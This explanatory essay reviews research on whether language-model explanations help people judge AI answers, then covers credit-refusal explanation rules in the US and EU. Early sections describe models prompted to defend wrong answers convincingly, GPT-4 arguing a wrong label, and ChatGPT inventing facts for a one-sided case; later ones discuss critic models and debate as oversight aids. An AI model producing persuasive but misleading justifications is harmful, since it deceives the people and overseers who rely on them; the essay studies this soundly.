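A language model asked to explain why an answer is right will usually produce an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave language models the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and told them to convince an audience that it was correct. People rated how convincing the answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. With GPT-4's explanations, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53.

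The increases were only 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. The ratings were also unstable, since the average for the same answers before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three groups. A second-best answer is often defensible, so some readers who found it more convincing were not badly mistaken.

One example from GPT-4 shows how an explanation can support a wrong answer without misstating the source. The task was to decide whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. The first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second clearly follows from the first. GPT-4 was prompted to defend the label "neutral", which means that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it. It wrote that the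 second sentence leaves out the boys' clothes and the path, which is true but has no bearing on whether the sentence follows. A reader who checked every detail against the source would find no error, because the explanation addressed a different question.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied what a deliberate deceiver could achieve with explanations. They showed 205 people right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, with explanations a language model had written to support those answers. Participants trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones when they said they based their trust on the explanation, but trusted wrong answers much less when they relied on their own knowledge.

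The researchers had discarded the least trustworthy explanations, so their results don't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people. They also measured ratings of trust, not decisions. But explanations can mislead people without anyone intending it, because a company that asks an explainer model why another model gave its answer is asking for a defence of that answer, and some of the answers will be wrong.

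### An explanation written for a different case

If readers use the content of an explanation, an explanation of a different case should help them less than an explanation of the case they are judging. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a set of five experiments with 2,730 judgements. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human judges and assessed a conventional machine-learning model's forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models had written the explanations from the forecasting model's Shapley values.

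| The judge's task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with one written for a different week) |
| Predict how a changed input would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without their explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
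| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the explanations were useless. In the placebo experiment, the result for the real explanation was compatible with anything from moderate harm to substantial benefit. In the first three experiments, the judges were also shown the Shapley values, which the prose mostly restated.

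Lukassen and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of an explanation raises confidence. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The evidence is suggestive, since the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, adding an explanation to the Shapley values and other figures did not significantly raise confidence either.

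The result in the last row is much clearer. The researchers altered the record of earlier weeks so that consumption looked too low in winter and too high in summer, then ran the forecasting model on the false data. The explanations described the resulting forecasts as if nothing were odd, and the judges recognised half as many of these forecasts as unreliable when they had explanations as when they did not. With the original data, explanations raised the share of forecasts that the judges correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. In both cases, the judges called more forecasts reliable when they had an explanation, whether or not the forecasts were reliable.

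These explanations were based on evidence about the forecasting model, which an explainer that sees only the input and the answer doesn't have, but the extra evidence didn't help with this task. An accurate account of which inputs drove a forecast can reassure a reader who should be asking whether those inputs are true.

Explanations like these can still score highly. The process that produced them came from an earlier study, where explanations scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, compared written explanations with raw Shapley values for predictions of which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. The written explanations scored 0.807 on what the paper calls human-aligned metrics, compared with 0.558 for the Shapley values.

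That is an advantage, because doctors cannot use an explanation they don't understand. But the language model also received the patient's clinical notes and a store of medical knowledge, so its text contained more than a translation of the Shapley values. The higher score may be partly due to a better description of the patient. The metrics also measure the quality of the explanation, not whether it helps a doctor notice a wrong prediction.

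### Whether readers can check the claims

Readers can protect themselves against a wrong explanation if they can compare it with the source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works with 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, using facts from Wikipedia. The participants were in five groups, each with a different kind of help.

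| What participants saw besides the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with neither. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed. They would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict, since ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims.

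If the model is right a fraction *a* of the time, reader accuracy is 87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) percent with explanations and 79*a* + 54(1 − *a*) percent with the passages. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.70, so readers do better with explanations if the model is right more often than that. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate model's explanations in the same way. The study used GPT-3.5, and today's models are right far more often, which favours explanations on average, though not when the model is wrong.

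No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reasons. It does show that putting the source beside a wrong explanation is not always enough to stop it misleading readers. When the explanation was wrong, adding the passages raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance, and people who had only the passages got 54%.

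Access to the evidence worked better in an experiment that made it easy to read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two short documents that opened in the same window. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39% when an explanation justified the verdict, and 32% when it described the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not significant, so the explanations caused no measurable overreliance.

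Even so, the explanations replaced some of the reading. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups with one. Some participants compared the explanation with the evidence and took any mismatch as a sign that the AI had misread its evidence. The option to do more research may also have encouraged caution, because it let participants reject a verdict without knowing the right answer.

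In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants had to click links to see the evidence, and they clicked at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases. The links still reduced acceptance of wrong answers, probably in part because the linked pages were generally accurate. Citations can increase acceptance of wrong answers when nobody checks them. Fan and colleagues found that citing studies and statistics was one of the most reliable ways to make people trust an explanation.

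Readers can sometimes find the error without any source, because the explanation contradicts itself. For the question about Brazil, the explanation of the wrong answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with no explanation. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were also the most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation among people who had only the explanation. People who also had the passages relied mostly on those. More capable models may contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to find this way.

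The strongest practical evidence that checkable explanations help comes from courts. A *default judgment* is a ruling against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that the claimant's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited the case documents raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, over 204 case reviews. It also cut review time by 24% to 34% for most requirements. The reviewers had a definite question and the documents that settled it, so citations showed them where to look, as they could for a tenant with a question about a 60-page contract.

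Even experts miss errors when they check a model's output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of language models that assesses videos of teaching. When researchers planted errors in its assessments, experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the assessment reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it left something out. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to search the whole source instead of looking up a single claim.

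### Defending the answer or assessing it

In the fact-checking study, participants also judged claims after ChatGPT had argued both for and against them, instead of defending one verdict. This raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right, because people also read a case for the wrong side. By the same calculation as before, two-sided arguments are better only if the model is right less than about 60% of the time.

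Some of the arguments for the wrong side were convincing because ChatGPT invented facts for them. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly wrote that he ranked fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. In other cases, ChatGPT could not make a case for the wrong side, so both arguments reached the same conclusion, which participants took as a strong hint about the right answer.

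*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar trade-off from two studies of people supervising a model that they knew was usually right. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but none of the methods was better overall. In the second study, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including its wrong ones. So letting people check an answer is not enough if they look mainly for evidence that supports it.

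The most favourable result for explanations comes from a study that used a different instruction to generate them. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks candidates to analyse short written arguments. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that six of its ten answers were right. For the explanations, they asked it to describe each of the four options in turn and explain how it related to the argument. Each row of the table describes 20 students.

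| What students saw besides ChatGPT-5's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanations by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here both *r* and *s* rose. The students given ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group more accurate than ChatGPT-5 itself, but they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

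For the visual puzzles, by contrast, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the choice it thought best. In a separate experiment with 100 students, those who read its explanations corrected only 16% of the wrong answers. This was the lowest share of any group that saw an AI's answer, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The instructions are one possible reason for the contrast, since an assessment of every option gives the reader something to weigh against the model's answer. But the models and tasks also differed, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose may suit verbal problems better than visual ones. An experiment that varied only the instructions would show whether they made the difference.

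An explainer can also be used to find faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to critique code written by other language models. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic models also found more bugs than paid human reviewers, and they identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

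The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Teams of a person and a critic found about as many real bugs as critics alone and reported fewer false ones. The person's job is manageable because a critique makes a specific claim about a specific piece of code, which a programmer can test. A defence of the same code is harder to test because it claims that there are no bugs to find.

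A model told to criticise an answer may not examine it independently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) analyses debates in which language models proposed, criticised and judged answers, with no human readers. When critics assessed an answer correctly, they had worked through the problem themselves in 95% to 100% of their reviews. In 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, they had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem, such as its proposed rule, and checked the answer against that.

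The same mistake is possible with the lease in which clause 14 lets tenants leave early but clause 52 removes that right for tenants with a discount. If a model cites clause 14 to tell a tenant with a discount that they may leave early, a critic that checks only whether clause 14 contains that right will approve the answer. A critic that reads the lease to find out when this tenant may leave might find clause 52.

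## Credit refusals, where the law asks for the actual reasons

A loan applicant cannot find out why the lender refused their application by reading it, because the lender's scoring model determined the result and the application doesn't show which details led to that result.

### A refusal explained from the file

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 640 points, and the lender approves scores of 600 or more. The model subtracts 10 points from one applicant's score for large credit card debts and 70 for having lived at the same address for only eight months, so the lender refuses the application. An explainer model receives the file and the refusal, and generates the explanation that the applicant owes too much relative to income. The debts are real, and most loan officers would find the explanation sensible.

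| Applicant's situation | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|
| As in the application | 640 − 10 − 70 = 560 | Refuse |
| No debts, same address history | 640 − 70 = 570 | Refuse |
| Same debts, two years at the address | 640 − 10 = 630 | Approve |

The debts did not cause this refusal, though they may be a good reason to refuse the loan. If the applicant spends six months paying off the cards and then reapplies, the lender will refuse again. Moving to a cheaper flat to pay the debts faster will restart the address history and leave the applicant further from approval. If the eight months were a clerical error, the explanation gives the applicant no reason to look for it.

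The explanation also misleads an auditor who is looking for discrimination. Suppose the auditor compares 1,000 applicants with similar incomes and debts, half of whom recently moved to the country. The lender refused 300 of the 500 recent arrivals and 100 of the other 500, and the explainer cited debt in all 400 refusals. From the explanations alone, the auditor might conclude that the lender treated both groups alike. The refusal rates of 60% and 20% show that something other than debt must be involved, but the explanations don't help identify it. The auditor has to learn that the model uses address history before asking whether the lender may lawfully use it.

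### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system actually scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see what that factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. A short label such as "length of residence" is enough, and the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

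The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and to cite the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people lost an average of 15 points for debt and 5 for address history. The applicant in the example lost 10 for debt and 70 for address history, which is 5 points better than their average on debt and 65 points worse on address history. Under this method, the lender would cite address history as a reason for the refusal, but not debt.

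That calculation is easy when each factor has its own points. Many newer models combine factors without giving each one separate points, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars about them. In announcing the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this holds even when the lender cannot identify the reasons. In the second, published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal.

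The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how the rules apply to complex models, but their duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what that meant.

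According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, the lender could write that it would have approved the application if the applicant had lived at the address for two years, which an explainer could not determine from the file alone.

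A company also cannot refuse to explain just by invoking trade secrets. It has to give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, here the lender. Under the current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its main addition to the GDPR may therefore be for refusals where an employee made the final decision with the help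 of a score. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but loan applicants probably cannot use it yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The amended transitional rules also generally exempt systems that were in use before the chapter's starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender's existing model might therefore remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027.

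### True reasons that applicants cannot read

These rules also exclude explanations that are accurate but unintelligible. The judgment requires the explanation to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" (quoted by datenschutz notizen), and the Court held that merely communicating an algorithm does not meet this standard. Most applicants would learn little from a table of Shapley values and nothing from a list of a network's activations.

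A lender therefore needs an explanation that the applicant can understand and that is true of the credit model. The obvious approach is to compute the reasons from the credit model and have a language model put them into words. It takes less work to have the language model infer the reasons from the application.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested language models in both roles. They used 39,239 loans made through LendingClub between 2007 and 2011, each described by 24 features. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict default. For each prediction, they ranked the features by their contributions, using the fixed weights of the logistic regression and Shapley values for XGBoost. They then gave 500 test cases, half of which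 the prediction model had got wrong, to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the translator test, the language model received the 24 feature names in order of importance and had to return them in the same order. Only one of the 3,000 outputs contained an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "2 Years".

This is weaker evidence for language models as translators than it sounds. The models were instructed only to copy the list, which an ordinary computer program could do without error. They were not allowed to explain anything, so they wrote no prose and did not say whether a feature had helped or harmed the borrower.

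In the other test, the language model received the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking. It had to name the four features that had contributed most. Geng and colleagues chose four because refusal notices usually give only a few reasons. The score is the share of the true top four that the language model named:

overlap = (number of features in both top fours) ÷ 4

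Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give an average overlap of 4/24, or 16.7%. In some runs, the prompt also included two other borrowers and the correct top four features for each.

| Explainer model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
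| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without examples, the language models did little better than chance, and in three of the six comparisons they did worse. None of their nearly 3,000 answers named all four features. The best result with examples came from GPT-4-turbo on the logistic regression, where it named all four in 13 of 500 cases.

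Scores below chance suggest that the language models relied on consistent assumptions about what matters in lending and that the logistic regression weighted factors differently. Geng and colleagues suggest that such general assumptions fit XGBoost better because it predicted more accurately. If so, guessed explanations are least reliable for lenders with the least accurate models, whose applicants have the most reason to dispute a refusal.

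The low scores probably overstate the errors somewhat. Some features are nearly duplicates: in every borrower record printed in the paper, the highest and lowest credit scores are exactly four points apart. A sensible explainer would be unlikely to include both among its four reasons, but the correct list sometimes does. The rankings also include features that helped the borrower. In one example given to the language models, the top feature for the borrower least likely to default was an annual income of $6 million. A refusal notice needs only the factors that counted against the applicant, so even a perfectly copied ranking could lead a lender to cite a strength as a reason for refusal.

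### When the explainer writes sentences

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, studied the prose a translator produces. Their scoring model gave a 94% probability of default to a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. They gave a small language model (2.7 billion parameters) the applicant's details and the four most important factors, with numbers showing each factor's direction, and told it to describe how the factors changed the risk.

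The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans made the risk high. According to the attributions, the age, income and venture plans had lowered the risk. The explanation never mentioned the size of the loan, which had raised the risk about three times as much as any other factor. This is a single case from a weak language model, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors about whether a factor raised or lowered a prediction, but still make some.

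The problem remains when the scorer is itself a language model. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three open language models estimate the chance that borrowers would repay, and asked each model whether a borrower's debt relative to income affects the application positively, negatively or not at all. Gemma 2 9B answered that the effect is negative, but its Shapley values showed that high debt tended to raise its estimates of repayment. A lender that relied on Gemma's answer could tell refused applicants to reduce their debts even though those debts had raised their estimated chance of repayment.

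Even a correct translation can leave out what the applicant needs to know. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a record of an earlier default ranked only 16th of 17 features in importance. They attribute this to another feature, the "loan grade", which already reflected the borrower's credit history. A notice that cites the grade would be true of the model but little better than telling the applicant that the score was too low. The lender would have to trace the grade back to the information used to set it.

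### A role the law could accept

Under these standards, a lender could use a language model to write up reasons that the lender had already computed from the scoring model and checked, but the lender would remain responsible for the result. An explainer given only the applicant's file and the refusal could not supply the reasons the law requires, however good its knowledge of lending. It could still help an employee reconsider a refusal by setting out the evidence for and against the applicant.

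The lender would first have to check the computed reasons. It could change the address history in a sample of refused applications, run the scoring model again and see whether the scores change as those reasons imply. The choice of attribution method can also affect which reasons a notice gives. When Pratama and Tseng compared Shapley values with LIME, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three.

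The next check is on the text. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic tests for each explanation:

1. Every factor it names is on the list that the language model received.
2. It gives the correct direction for each factor.
3. It mentions the most important factor.

If a text fails any of these tests, the lender sends a fixed template instead. For US notices, the third test should cover every principal reason, since the lender is not allowed to omit any. A US lender may decide to use the template in all cases, because short labels satisfy Regulation B. A language model is more useful in Europe, where the explanation has to describe how the lender used the data.

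Before relying on the system, the lender should test it on lists that contradict common sense. Geng and colleagues suggest giving the language model shuffled rankings and irrelevant features, along with the applicant's details, to see whether its explanation follows the list or common assumptions about credit. Testing only ordinary cases could miss a model that ignores the list, because the list would often match those assumptions.

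The sample also has to be large. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen notices, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate such a sample would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, that would be about 1,000 false notices. The lender would also need to sample different groups of applicants separately, because an error that mainly affects recent arrivals, for example, could be rare overall.

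None of these checks shows whether applicants understand the notice. The lender could test that by giving people a notice, asking what they would change before applying again, and running the scoring model on the changed application.
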